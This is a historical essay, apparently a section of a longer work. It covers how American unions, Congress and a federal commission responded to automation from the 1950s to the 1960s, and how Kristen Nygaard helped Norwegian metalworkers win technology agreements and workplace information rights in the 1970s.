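According to Morris, Reuther used the guaranteed wage in 1953 as an argument against a resolution for a 30-hour week, so the UAW's demand was at least a year older than the automation committee's report. Seasonal layoffs in the car industry were reason enough for it. Automation gave the union a new argument, but the engineers shouldn't get credit for the benefits, because a strike threat at companies that were selling cars as fast as they could make them probably did more to win them.

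The committee placed a shorter week next on the union's agenda after the guaranteed wage, so the 30-hour week had to wait until the union had won that wage. By April 1963, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine reported, unions were asking for a week of about 35 hours with no loss of pay. In 1962, the steelworkers had instead won periodic long vacations, called "sabbatical leaves" in the contracts, from two can manufacturers.

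### Congress holds hearings

The CIO got its investigation in October 1955, when a congressional subcommittee under Representative Wright Patman of Texas heard more than twenty witnesses over nine days. This time the employers came, including the president of General Electric and a vice president of Ford, as did several makers of automatic machinery. Diebold and Buckingham testified again, alongside Reuther, Carey and Beirne.

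In *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), the subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report noted with satisfaction that no witness had opposed automation. It was most disturbed by a shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers, especially since Russia was training more of them. It thought automation would directly affect only a small part of the labor force, and that repair shops, filling stations and other services would provide many new jobs. For that reason, and because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to pursuing high employment, it saw no need for "specific broad-gage economic legislation".

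The subcommittee accepted some of what the unions had told it. It agreed that older workers could find their skills suddenly worthless, and that automation in Detroit could cause unemployment in South Bend, Indiana, the home of the struggling carmaker Studebaker. It recommended that employers pay for retraining and displacement out of their savings from automation, but companies faced no penalty for ignoring this advice.

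The subcommittee also rebuked some technologists, without naming them. It said that some of those "busy in advancing the technical side of laborsaving machines" still seemed unaware of what their work meant for the economy.

Reuther and the employers continued the argument in public. Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, called the fears "just plain silly," as Time reported. He pointed out that telephone companies had installed dial phones throughout the 1940s but employed 159,000 more operators at the end of the decade than at the beginning. This is consistent with Beirne's figure of 17,000 jobs lost in 1954, because demand for calls grew fast enough to offset the jobs replaced by machines in the 1940s but not in 1954. Fairless's figures showed that employment could rise during automation, which few people at the CIO conference would have denied, but an operator whose exchange was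 about to convert could not tell from them whether she would keep her job.

The subcommittee had cautioned that it was writing in prosperous times and that a serious recession might change the outlook. A recession began in 1957. Congress did not fund retraining on a large scale until the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962.

### Reuther asks the scientists for a permanent arrangement

The CIO had merged with the American Federation of Labor (AFL) at the end of 1955. Reuther headed the combined federation's Industrial Union Department, which held a conference in Washington on January 7, 1959, called Labor and Science in a Changing World. In *Priorities for Peace and Survival*, Reuther (1959) thanked the academics for coming and said he wanted to meet them regularly. He proposed a permanent "science-labor foundation" through which scientists, educators and unions could work together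 on common problems.

He also wanted a central technical clearinghouse. General Motors knew what automation was doing to the car industry, he said, and DuPont knew the chemical industry, but nobody could judge the combined effect. Workers in Detroit, where 13% of the labor force was still out of work, wanted to know what automation would look like in five years. With a technical staff, the clearinghouse could collect what the companies knew and help the government and the public prepare.

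The proposed foundation could have told unions what the machines could do, since scientists knew that. The clearinghouse would have told them when a particular company planned to install the machines and in which plant, but only the company knew that, so the clearinghouse depended on employers handing over their plans. Reuther did not explain why they would. He offered the idea with little hope, remarking that "there doesn't ever seem to be a rush to grab my proposals".

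He was right about that. No permanent foundation of scientists and unions appears to have come out of the 1959 conference, just as nothing had come of the joint council he and Wiener had discussed years before. The government eventually appointed a commission on automation that included Reuther, but it was temporary.

### John Snyder and the machinists' foundation

John Snyder, the president and chairman of U.S. Industries, which made automatic machinery, had testified at the 1955 hearings. In the early 1960s he became one of the most outspoken people warning that automation was destroying jobs. He said machines were replacing 40,000 American workers a week. That would be about two million a year, while the labor force was also growing.

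The Detroit Free Press article *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet* (1965) pointed out that Snyder had no reliable statistics to support the figure, and that Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor, had none for the opposite view. Even if the figure was right, it covered only jobs lost to machines. Unemployment fell between 1961 and 1965, so if machines were replacing two million workers a year, most of those workers, or others in their place, were finding jobs.

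Unlike most union officials, Snyder knew what his machines could do and who was buying them, but his figure also served as advertising for them. Talking about the damage did less for his business, and he backed this talk with some of his company's money.

In 1962 U.S. Industries and the International Association of Machinists, whose president was Albert Hayes, set up the American Foundation on Automation and Employment. The foundation was to study how automation affected workers and look for ways to retrain those who lost their jobs and find them new ones. The company financed it with a payment for each automatic machine it sold or leased. This was a modest version of Wiener's idea that some of the profits from automation should go to labor.

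The people whom Snyder's machines displaced mostly worked for his customers, who contributed to the fund only through whatever he added to the price. His competitors contributed nothing, so a large payment per machine would have lost him sales, and a small one would not have retrained many people. A levy on every manufacturer would have avoided this problem, but only Congress could have imposed one.

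Snyder and Hayes both joined the federal National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Snyder died while serving on it, and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, replaced him in July 1965, according to the commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy*. The labor mediator Theodore Kheel took over the foundation after Snyder's death, and around 1970 it opened a center in Manhattan called Automation House. It is unclear when the foundation closed or how many displaced workers it helped find new jobs. It began as a deal between a manufacturer and a union, and seems to have become mainly a place for research and discussion.

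### Should the leaders have asked the workers?

Union leaders in these years almost always began by saying they welcomed automation. Reuther wrote that "you cannot hide from technological progress" and that the labor movement, being progressive, must not stand in its way. He wanted the gains without the suffering that had accompanied the first industrial revolution.

Raya Dunayevskaya, a Marxist writer and former secretary to Leon Trotsky, thought this missed what workers were objecting to. In *Marxism and Freedom* (1958), she drew on the coal strikes of 1949 and 1950, when mining companies were introducing the continuous miner, a machine that cuts and loads coal in one operation. She wrote that the miners were asking what kind of labor people should do. For them, the machine meant faster, more strenuous work as well as lost jobs, while labor leaders and intellectuals talked about automation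 in general and the leisure it would one day bring.

The historian Jason Resnikoff makes a related criticism in *Labor's End* (2021). He argues that automation was as much an idea about progress as a type of machine, and that employers applied the word to many changes that sped up human work or made it worse instead of removing it. Union leaders who believed that machines were eliminating factory labor had less reason to fight over its conditions, so they bargained for money and time off and left management in control of the work.

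The UAW committee's report partly supports this. It contains demands on pay, seniority, retraining and hours, but none on the speed of automated lines or on giving workers a say in their design. The committee asked for studies of manpower and productivity, but did not propose asking members what they thought of the machines. Nor did the CIO put workers from the automated plants on its platform in April 1955. *The challenge of automation*, the published papers of the National Conference on Automation, consists of contributions by the senator, the three experts and union officials. The committee did contest control of the shop floor in other ways. It did not want arbitrators to decide new job classifications, and it told skilled workers to resist management's attempts to merge their trades.

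Other left-wing critics shared more of Reuther's outlook than they admitted. Morris and Chester both mocked his belief that capitalism could solve the problem, but neither suggested that workers might not want the machines. Morris was enthusiastic about automation, but only in the Soviet Union, where he believed nobody lost a job to it.

The leaders had practical reasons for their position. If the UAW had kept automatic machinery out of one company, rivals could have undersold that company and taken its customers, as Detroit was already doing to South Bend. To stop the machines, a union would have had to keep them out everywhere, including in plants it had not organized. Kolko includes the bleak observation that Samuel Gompers had fought the machine in the cigar trade "and the union went to hell", while John L. Lewis of the miners had not fought it and his members were "out like a light."

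That is a good argument against trying to ban automation, but the miners' question was also about what the work would be like for those who stayed. A union can accept a machine and still bargain over how fast it runs and how many people tend it. To do that, the union needs to know how the machine changes the working day, and the people running it could have told Reuther more about that than Diebold could.

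## The Triple Revolution memorandum and the federal automation commission, 1964 to 1966

A government can respond to a warning about automation in ways a union can't. It can cut taxes so that people spend more, hire the unemployed, or pay an income to people who have never had a union. But officials work with national averages, and a clerk whose office is about to install a computer needs a promise from one employer. Officials' interest also depends on how worried voters are, which changes with the unemployment rate.

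In March 1964 a group of writers, academics and campaigners sent a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution* to President Lyndon Johnson, the leaders of both houses of Congress and the Secretary of Labor. The group, which called itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), included advice for unions but named none among the recipients, so the memorandum was not a direct warning to them.

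### From machines to a guaranteed income

"The Triple Revolution" described revolutions in weapons, civil rights and production. It called the last one "cybernation", meaning the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, much as Wiener had described it to Reuther.

"The Triple Revolution" argued that a job both produces goods and gives the worker a wage to buy them with. When a machine takes over the job, it still produces the goods, but the worker loses the wage. Displaced workers live on unemployment insurance or welfare and buy only necessities, so other firms sell less and lay off their own workers. A country could therefore have idle factories and poor people even though it could produce enough for everyone.

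The signers thought it was becoming too hard to put displaced workers back in jobs by raising total spending, as most economists would have done. They estimated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year just to stop unemployment from rising, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. Better machines would make the task harder every year. The signers concluded that the government should stop relying on jobs to distribute income and guarantee every individual and family an adequate income "as a matter of right".

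"The Triple Revolution" drew most of its evidence from official statistics. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, and unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. The signers estimated that more than eight million people wanted jobs, including those who had given up looking, which was twice the official number. They also wrote that a durable machine might cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced, which means it would pay for itself in four months, leaving aside running costs. They didn't say which machine this was or who was buying it, which a union would have wanted to know.

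For the transition, "The Triple Revolution" proposed public works, low-cost housing, better transit, higher taxes on excess profits and the training of 100,000 more teachers a year. Two signers, the economist Robert Theobald and the auto worker James Boggs, objected in a footnote that machines would take new conventional jobs too. If the rest of the memorandum was right, their objection was reasonable, since public works would only postpone the problem.

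"The Triple Revolution" advised unions to bargain for people who had lost their jobs to machines as well as for those still at work. It also advised them to organize the unemployed and white-collar workers, and to get a say in how their large pension funds were invested. Bargaining for the displaced is difficult because they have no labor to withdraw, so their former colleagues would have to strike for them. Pension money would give a union some influence even if its members' labor became less valuable.

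### Who signed, and who answered

The pamphlet lists 34 signers, and a 35th, David Bazelon, signed only the covering letter. It identifies none of them as a maker of automatic machinery. Louis Fein was a computer consultant and Alice Mary Hilton a consultant on automation. Ralph Helstein of the packinghouse workers was the only union president, and Ben Seligman directed research for the Retail Clerks. Most of the others were professors, writers, editors or peace campaigners, among them the chemist Linus Pauling and the student activist Tom Hayden. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, the drafters were Theobald, the science writer Gerard Piel and W. H. Ferry, who was associated with the Fund for the Republic, a foundation. They could argue about what automation would do to the economy, but had little inside knowledge of what was coming to any particular industry.

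Lee White, a White House lawyer, replied on April 6. He promised "thoughtful consideration" and listed what the President was already doing, including the war on poverty and a proposed commission on technological change. The signers had written in their covering letter that such measures seemed bound to fall short.

CESJ's *Own the Machine* (2012) reproduces a 1964 magazine article that called the memorandum's signers "far-out thinkers". It is unclear what most union leaders thought of the memorandum, but Reuther and two other union leaders later signed a government report that rejected as an "extreme view" the idea that a glut of productivity was about to make paid employment obsolete.

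### The commission and its evidence

That report came from the commission White had mentioned. President Johnson (1964) had asked for the commission in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* on March 9, two weeks before the memorandum's signers wrote to him, so it was not a response to them. The first bill to create such a commission dated from July 1963. The U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) includes a submission that Albert Hayes, president of the machinists' union, made while senators were considering that bill.

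*Public Law 88-444* (1964) gave the federal automation commission fourteen members from outside the government, at least two of them from unions and two from management. The commission could spend up to $1 million and had until January 1, 1966, to report on the effects of technology over the next ten years and recommend what to do about them.

Johnson appointed Reuther, Hayes and Joseph Beirne of the telephone workers to the commission. The industrialists included Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, Edwin Land of Polaroid, Philip Sporn of American Electric Power and John Snyder, whom Thomas Watson of IBM later replaced. The economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the civil rights leader Whitney Young also served. Howard Bowen, the president of the University of Iowa, was chairman. Reuther, who had twice failed to set up a permanent body of scientists and unionists, now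 met makers of computers and electronic components two days a month. But the commission's job was to agree on national policy, and Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because IBM sold them.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress ordered dozens of studies from outside experts and government agencies. In one, Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations and found that the average time from discovery to first commercial use had fallen from 37 years early in the century to 14 years after the Second World War. The commission thought it might take another five years for an innovation to have a large effect on the economy. It concluded that most discoveries that would matter in the next decade were already far enough along to identify. Twenty innovations are a small sample, but if the commission was right, engineers could have told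 unions about many machines years before employers installed them.

Computers did not seem to be spreading everywhere. A contributor to The New York Review of Books, who previewed some of the commission's evidence, cited a study of 36 industries that mentioned no likely use for computers in 16 of them and only office uses in another six. Beirne's telephone workers' union had also gone directly to an expert, John Diebold, who had reassured the CIO's delegates ten years earlier. His consulting firm produced a study of automation in communications for the union in April 1965.

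### Why the commission blamed demand

The commission began its explanation of unemployment with arithmetic. If workers produce 3% more per hour and customers buy only 3% more, firms need no extra hours of work. If the labor force is also growing, the new workers find no jobs. To keep the unemployment rate steady, output must therefore grow at the combined rate of productivity and labor force growth, minus any percentage fall in the hours each person works.

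The commission expected productivity across the economy to grow by 2.8% a year in the following years and the labor force by 1.9%. Working hours had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4% a year, so output would have to grow by more than about 4.3 or 4.4% a year for unemployment to fall. The memorandum's $30 billion was roughly 5% of national output, so the two groups nearly agreed on how fast the economy had to grow, but they disagreed about whether the government could make it grow that fast.

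The commission found its answer in the record since the war:

| Period | Yearly growth in output | Unemployment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1953 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 1953 to 1960 | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| 1960 to 1965 | slightly over 4.5% | 4.1% |

Productivity in the private economy rose at a trend rate of 3.2% a year in all three postwar periods, compared with 2% in the 35 years before the end of the war. This acceleration began well before 1960, the year to which the memorandum dated the first visible upsurge of cybernation. Much of it took place on farms, and without agriculture the postwar rate was 2.5%. Farm employment fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, a larger displacement than any that computers had caused.

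The commission thought that spending had begun to grow too slowly after 1953. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," it wrote. Machines helped determine who lost their jobs, while total demand determined how many people stayed unemployed and for how long. The commission compared the labor market to a line in which employers hire from the front. Schooling moves people forward, discrimination pushes them back, and demand determines how far down the line employers have to go.

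Seligman disputed this in Commentary's *Automation and the State*. He argued that output had grown by as much as 6% in some recent years without creating jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. Car, steel, food and clothing companies served mature markets, and he doubted they would ever sell enough to rehire the people they had let go. The expansion after the 1964 tax cut was a good test of his argument. In 1965, unemployment among people with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6% to 5.9%, while among college graduates it fell only from 1.5% to 1.4%. Employers were hiring less-educated workers they had previously passed over, whether or not the new jobs were in the old industries.

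Still, whether unemployment is blamed on weak demand or on technology depends partly on which one a government is willing to change. By the commission's own arithmetic, slower productivity growth would also have kept unemployment down. The commission rejected that course because it would have held back wages and living standards. This is a good reason to act on demand, but it doesn't show that machines played no part in unemployment.

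The economist Wassily Leontief raised a deeper objection in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He thought the federal commission had avoided the real question of how to divide income between people who live by their work and people who own the machines. He imagined a 1907 commission on the employment of horses, when cars were first appearing. Its staff would have seen horses working shorter hours and eating more oats every year, and would have calculated how much extra demand would keep them all busy. Then trucks and tractors replaced the horses, and no amount of government spending could have saved their jobs, though Leontief noted that a horse with stocks and bonds would have done well.

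In 1965, though, firms that wanted more output still needed people to produce it, even people who had not finished grade school, so the commission was right about its own decade. Its mandate covered only ten years, and it had not shown that firms would always need people to raise output.

### Jobs, an income floor and notice

The commission's first recommendation was to keep demand growing, through tax cuts or public spending, until unemployment fell to 3.5% or lower. It wanted the government to provide useful jobs in hospitals, schools, parks and similar places for people whom employers still would not hire. It proposed to start with $2 billion for 500,000 jobs, or $4,000 each, and estimated that public services could use 5.3 million such workers.

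The commission wanted an income floor for families who could not support themselves by working. It asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the Treasury pays people whose income falls below a set level. Existing welfare programs usually cut benefits by a dollar for every dollar a family earned, so a parent who found a small job might gain nothing. If the set level were $3,000 and the Treasury paid half the shortfall, a family earning $1,000 would receive another $1,000. If it earned $2,000, it would receive $500 and end up $500 better off. The commission estimated that covering half the national shortfall would cost $5 to $8 billion a year.

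The commission's proposal resembles the memorandum's guaranteed income. But the signers of the memorandum wanted to pay people because they thought jobs were disappearing, while the commission expected nearly everyone to go on working and wanted to help those who couldn't.

Other proposals aimed to help workers change jobs through retraining, two years of free education after high school, money for families who had to move, a national computer system to match people with vacancies, and better unemployment benefits, which then averaged about 35% of former earnings. The commission also referred a UAW idea to the Treasury for study. Half of each company's existing tax credit for new equipment would go into a fund for five years. If the company displaced workers, the fund would help pay for their retraining or lost wages, and the company would get back whatever was left. Unlike Snyder's payment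 on his own machines, this would have applied to every firm that claimed the credit.

The commission urged employers to warn workers about new machines but did not recommend requiring it. It found that formal agreements on notice existed but that the periods were generally short. It urged notice despite employers' fears that workers would leave early or stop trying, and that competitors would learn their plans. Recent research suggested that few workers would leave early if doing so cost them their severance pay. The commission also suggested regular conferences where officials, employers and unions would share what they knew about coming technology. Like the clearinghouse Reuther had asked for in 1959, these conferences would have depended on employers volunteering their plans. The commission noted that the United States was the only industrialized country where a company could close a large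 plant without notice, but it did not ask Congress to change that.

The commission also criticized unions and employers for leaving such problems to exhausted negotiators every two or three years, and recommended continuous discussion. Its members could not agree on anything useful about working hours, which Johnson had specifically asked them to consider.

Beirne, Hayes and Reuther endorsed the analysis but wrote in added comments that the report lacked urgency. They wanted the government to meet pressing social needs even if the Vietnam War left less money for other things, and to set minimum standards for welfare payments until the income floor was in place. They also asked for national economic planning on Western European lines, without compulsion. Sporn objected even to a permanent citizens' body on national goals, which he thought would leave the job to "a select elite". In their comments,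 the union leaders did not ask for a legal right to notice.

### Unemployment falls

Unemployment was 5.1% when Congress passed the law and 4.0% when the commission finished its report. It had fallen to 3.8% by February 1966, when the report came out, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). The tax cut had raised spending, and the war was raising it further. Officials had begun to worry about inflation, and a proposal to create half a million public jobs looked less pressing when employers were short of workers.

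Union leaders had other priorities too. The catalog entry for the Miller Center's *Conversation with Willard Wirtz* (1966), a White House recording, notes that Wirtz met them that month about the minimum wage and unemployment insurance. Time's *Labor* describes their anger at the administration's limits on pay raises and at its plan for a minimum wage of $1.60 an hour when they wanted $1.75. Yet this was a good time to bargain over automation. The commission had pointed out that displaced workers find new jobs most easily when business is good, and that employers tend to put off cutting jobs until a downturn, when workers have the fewest alternatives.

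The proposal for an income floor went to another commission, on the nation's welfare programs, which Johnson announced in January 1968 in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Social Security Amendments* (Johnson, 1968). The House passed a plan for a family income floor in 1970, but the Senate did not. In 1972 Congress created a federal income floor for people who were old, blind or disabled, which excluded healthy working-age people who had lost their jobs to machines. Congress also financed temporary public jobs in 1971 and insured private pensions in 1974. Both measures were roughly what the automation commission had suggested, though other people had also been campaigning for them.

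The memorandum's forecast soon looked wrong. Its signers had expected almost no new jobs in private industry, but total employment rose by 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965 alone, mostly in private firms. Robert Heilbroner, another signer, had warned that machines now threatened the sorting, filing and checking done by office workers, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) recounts. Clerical employment kept growing through the 1970s. The signers were more accurate about race. They wrote that Black unemployment was regularly more than twice the white rate, and it remained about twice as high for decades, whether the economy was strong or weak.

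The commission was right that technology would not cause mass unemployment in the next ten years, but too confident about what governments would do. Its employment projections for 1975 assumed 3% unemployment, but the actual rate was 8.5%, in a recession that followed a jump in oil prices. Productivity growth had slowed by then, so a surge of automation was not the cause. Workers who lost their jobs in that recession had no general legal right to advance notice of a plant closing, because Congress did not pass a law requiring it until 1988.

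## Kristen Nygaard and the Norwegian metalworkers, 1970 to 1985

Kristen Nygaard (1926–2002) was a Norwegian mathematician who, with his colleague Ole-Johan Dahl, invented Simula, the first object-oriented programming language and an ancestor of many languages in use today. He also spent much of the 1970s helping unions deal with computers. His work with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union led to contracts and then to a law, whereas Wiener's letter to Reuther never became a demand on an employer. In 1990 an American association, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, gave Nygaard its Norbert Wiener Prize (Bratteteig, Hannemyr and Kaasboll, 2003, *In Memory of Kristen Nygaard*).

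### Simula on the factory floor

Nygaard started work at the Norwegian Defense Research Establishment in 1948 and took up operational research in 1952. Operational researchers use mathematics to find the best way to deploy people and equipment, and the answer depends on the objective they are given. In *How many basic choices do we really make?*, Nygaard recalls that many officers were happy to have researchers supply "the correct solution" to disputed questions, and that his director welcomed the extra power this gave the institute. Nygaard preferred to state what each analysis had left out. The quarrel got worse, and in 1960 he left for the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute in Oslo.

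He and Dahl wrote Simula there to simulate complicated operations such as factories. A programmer describes each machine, order or worker as an "object" with its own data and behavior, and the computer simulates a working day, so a planner can see where queues would form before anyone moves a machine. The first version came out in the spring of 1965, and organizations in Norway, and even more in Sweden, immediately used it to plan their work and production facilities.

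A hypothetical example shows why this troubled him. A planner simulates a row of machines with three operators and finds that each is busy for half of every hour. With two operators, each is busy for 45 minutes and the machines stand idle slightly longer. If the lost output costs less than one operator's wage, two operators is the cheaper plan. The calculation is correct, but management alone chose its objective. The operators might well choose three, because the other plan takes away a colleague and half of each remaining operator's pauses.

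Nygaard saw such analyses changing the content of jobs, the pace of work and the contact between workers, mostly for the worse. He wanted analysts to judge each plan by the employees' objectives as well as management's, and to give both sides the results. The companies that paid for the analyses did not take him seriously. He wrote that he "could not disinvent Simula", and he still believed that computers made more ways of organizing society possible. Early in 1967 he decided to go to the unions and propose that they build their own knowledge of information technology.

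### From a lecture to a research project

Norway's Trade Union School had just decided to ask Nygaard to lecture at a course on the future of the labor movement. He went on to give more lectures at the school and in local unions. A discussion group followed, with members from engineering shops, chemical plants, transport, offices, hotels and restaurants, and Nygaard as its only researcher. Without any formal plan, the group did part of the work that Wiener and Reuther had intended for their joint council. Several of its younger members later became national union leaders.

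Nygaard's warning also came at a good time, because members of the Norwegian metalworkers' union already had questions about machines in their own plants. In the late 1960s, factories were installing numerically controlled machines, which cut metal by following coded instructions, and local branches were asking the union what to expect. Elgsaas and Hegna (2009), in *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions*, report that the national union was as uncertain as the branches. Reuther, by contrast, had been busy with pensions when he received Wiener's warning.

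The union's 1970 congress resolved to resist systems that treated people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor". The union would carry out its own studies where management would not cooperate. At Nygaard's suggestion, it applied to the state's research council for money to acquire knowledge at least equal to the employers'. No union had asked the council for such funding before. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, call the result the first major research project a Norwegian union had conducted without employers taking part.

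The council passed the application to its committee for the mechanical industry, which met in the offices of the industry's employers' association. The association did not want the union working with the "radical researchers" of the Norwegian Computing Center and tried to move the project to the technical university in Trondheim. Leif Skau, the union's leader, opposed the move, and work began at the Center in January 1971 with Nygaard in charge.

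Employers at four plants nevertheless agreed to let the project see all the information about their planning, control and data processing systems. Reuther's clearinghouse would have needed the same access. Nygaard thought Norwegian employers agreed because the unions were strong and took a responsible interest in how companies were run. He put union membership in Norway at about 80%.

### Actions instead of reports

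In the spring of 1971, Nygaard's team presented a conventional plan to examine the systems at the four plants, interview union members about what they wanted, and write guidelines for designers and unions. The steering committee, the local branches and the union's national board all liked the plan.

Over the summer Nygaard came to think it was wrong. Members who knew little about the systems could not say much of use in an interview. At the end there would be some reports and two knowledgeable researchers, but the branches would be no better able to act. The reports might sit unread on the shop stewards' shelves. (A shop steward is a worker whom fellow members elect to represent them at the workplace.)

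So in the autumn the team told the committee it wanted to start again with a new definition of a result. The project's results would be the actions the union took, locally or nationally, with the project's support. A report would be useful only if it led to such an action. The researchers insisted on a vote, and the committee adopted the definition unanimously.

After this change, union members did much of the research themselves, and the researchers acted as consultants. About 30 members at each plant joined working groups of six to eight people, chose the questions and wrote much of the reports. They then presented their findings to the other members, who voted on the important decisions in the usual way. At four Norwegian plants, at least, this answered Dunayevskaya's complaint that union leaders discussed automation without asking the people who worked with it.

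The groups first needed something to study. Nygaard did not want to teach them the courses that programmers and managers took, because he thought such material carried the values of the people who wrote it and that to accept it uncritically would be to "brainwash ourselves". Instead, he and Olav Terje Bergo wrote a textbook on planning, control and data processing, which was ready in May 1972. Hannemyr describes it as a practical introduction for union officers facing new information technology.

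The branch at Hydraulikk in Brattvåg wrote an action program on company policy. At Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker, the branch evaluated a new control system. The branch at NEBB, an electrical company in Oslo, studied the firm's systems, organization and working conditions. The branch at the Øglænd bicycle factory in Sandnes examined plans for a new production building. Nygaard reports that one branch persuaded its employer to make several important changes to a production control system.

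The best-documented change concerned weekend overtime. Union members at one plant complained that they were working more of it and would rather do their overtime on weekdays, but nobody knew why it had increased. The project's members found that planning periods in the production control system ended on Mondays, so work that had fallen behind during the week had to be finished over the weekend. The company had imported the system without adapting it and had not noticed this effect. According to Bratteteig and colleagues, the union got the deadline moved to Thursday. The workers had not known about the Monday deadline, and a programmer who found it in the system's documentation would have had no reason to think it mattered.

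The project still produced eight reports by the time it ended in the spring of 1973, and about 120 people helped write them. Defining a result as union action had a weakness, since a union can act without improving anyone's job. The action program at Brattvåg counted as a result as soon as the union adopted it, whatever the company did next. The definition also gave the researchers little reason to publish. Nygaard regretted that they never wrote a comprehensive account in English, and he suspected that nobody read the Norwegian reports that scholars kept citing. Most of what outsiders know about the project therefore comes from people who took part in it.

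### What a technology agreement required

Soon after the project ended, the tire maker Viking-Askim wanted a new computer system to control production, and its local union asked Nygaard for help in the talks. The talks produced Norway's first technology agreement, which Elgsaas and Hegna think was also the first in the world. They date it to 1974, while Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995), in *User Participation and Democracy*, date it to 1973. In 1975 the Norwegian Confederation of Trade Unions (LO) and the national employers' federation signed a similar framework agreement. The government and the public-sector unions also made one.

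The clauses are easiest to follow in an imaginary case. A tire company with 400 workers wants a computer to schedule its presses.

Management must first tell the shop stewards about the plan, early enough for their views to affect the decision. The explanation must be in language that people without computer training can follow, so a supplier's manual would not be enough. The language requirement addressed an old grievance. Elgsaas and Hegna write that workers had long experience of computer experts, brought in by employers, who could neither talk to them nor understand the problems that a new system caused.

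The workers may elect a data steward, who deals with computer systems as other stewards deal with pay or safety. The data steward can see the documents that describe the system. In the tire plant, those documents might show that the computer will set a target time for every press and record who misses it. The other stewards would probably not have learned this until the first worker was reprimanded.

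The data steward also gets training, because documents are of little use to someone who can't interpret them. Nygaard and his colleagues had learned this when they dropped their first plan. Employees who will work with the computer also have a right to retraining.

The union then takes part in developing the system. It might ask for longer target times, or for a rule letting the foreman override the schedule when a press is running hot. On a visit to New Zealand in 1980, Nygaard said the main provisions of such agreements were information, retraining and participation in development, according to *Agreements on new technology 'still few'*, a newspaper report from Christchurch.

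The union may negotiate over what the system stores about individual workers. Nygaard wrote in 1992 that Norway had few information systems, if any, that spied on their users.

These clauses did not let the union veto the computer or guarantee anyone's job. If the scheduling system made 20 of the 400 workers unnecessary, the union would know early and could argue, but it would have to find protection for those 20 elsewhere. Still, the employer had to tell the union about a system without being asked, whereas an American union had to know about a system before it could use its right to information.

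Nygaard estimated that Norway had about 2,000 data stewards by 1992. It is unclear how many companies made their own local agreements, or how often a data steward got a system changed.

### The law of 1977

The Working Environment Act of 1977 extended the main rights to every enterprise in Norway, including those without a union. Section 12 required employers to keep workers and their representatives continuously informed about the systems used to plan and carry out work, and about planned changes to them. Employers also had to give workers the training they needed to understand the systems, and workers had to take part in designing them. The law covered paper systems as well as computers.

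Elgsaas and Hegna call these provisions a direct result of the metalworkers' project. Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee, so he had some reason to see it that way. Bjerknes and Bratteteig trace the law to experiments in industrial democracy that LO and the employers had run together since the 1960s. Both could be right, since the joint experiments had made the organization of work a political subject, and the rule on planning systems closely follows the 1975 framework agreement.

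It also helped that the Labour Party, which had close ties to LO, was in power. Torbjørn Berntsen, who steered the bill through parliament, had led the metalworkers' branch at a large shipyard and knew people from the project. Norway also had so few computer experts interested in politics that the same ones kept meeting. In 1980 Nygaard and Elgsaas were both members of a Labour Party committee on computers chaired by Jan Balstad, who had served on the project's steering committee and now led the metalworkers' union. The committee welcomed the technology but thought it might cause considerable unemployment in the short run unless the government and the unions acted. It opposed shorter working hours as a remedy.

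The agreement outlasted the circumstances that produced it. *The Basic Agreement of 1994*, between the union confederation LO and the main employers' organization NHO, still listed a general agreement on computer-based systems among its supplements. NHO's current contract with the engineers' association NITO (2026) has a chapter on how companies use and develop technology. Workers elsewhere in Europe now also have information rights.

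### DEMOS and the danger of becoming a hostage

Norwegian unions for office and chemical workers ran similar projects later in the 1970s, as did unions in Denmark and Sweden. Nygaard and his colleagues wanted nobody to become indispensable, a principle he found "somewhat less pleasant to experience" when it applied to him. Two Danish colleagues told him about a week-long course at the Danish Trade Union School, and he began planning it enthusiastically. They then explained that Danish researchers should work with Danish unions and that he was not to come, except perhaps on the last day.

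The Swedish project, DEMOS (from the Swedish for "democratic control and planning"), began in 1975, and its researchers worked with several unions. They assumed that employers used computers to cut costs and take skill out of jobs, and that even polite discussion would not end the basic conflict between employers and workers.

When a company plans a new system, it often sets up a project group and invites a few employees to join. Those employees hear management's reasons every week, have no technical advice of their own, and end up sharing responsibility for decisions they couldn't change. Kraft and Bansler (1992), in *The Collective Resource Approach*, explain that the researchers feared such employees would become "hostages". Under the DEMOS model, the union set up its own study group alongside the company's, with outside experts if it could get them. This group investigated the system,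 worked out what the union wanted and discussed it with the rest of the membership before the union negotiated.

The Swedish state paid for much of this work. In 1976 parliament passed a law on workers' participation in company decisions and decided to set up the Swedish Center for Working Life, a research institute that would bring researchers and unions together. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011) reports that a payroll tax on all employers funded the institute. Since every employer paid, none could leave the cost to its competitors, as Snyder's rivals had done.

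### UTOPIA and the cardboard printer

By the end of the 1970s the researchers had found a limit to what unions could achieve through information and bargaining. A union might have every right to take part in choosing a system, but suppliers had designed all the systems on the market with managers in mind, so the union could choose only between products it disliked. The obvious next step was to design a better product, much as engineers at Lucas Aerospace in Britain had drawn up plans for products of their own.

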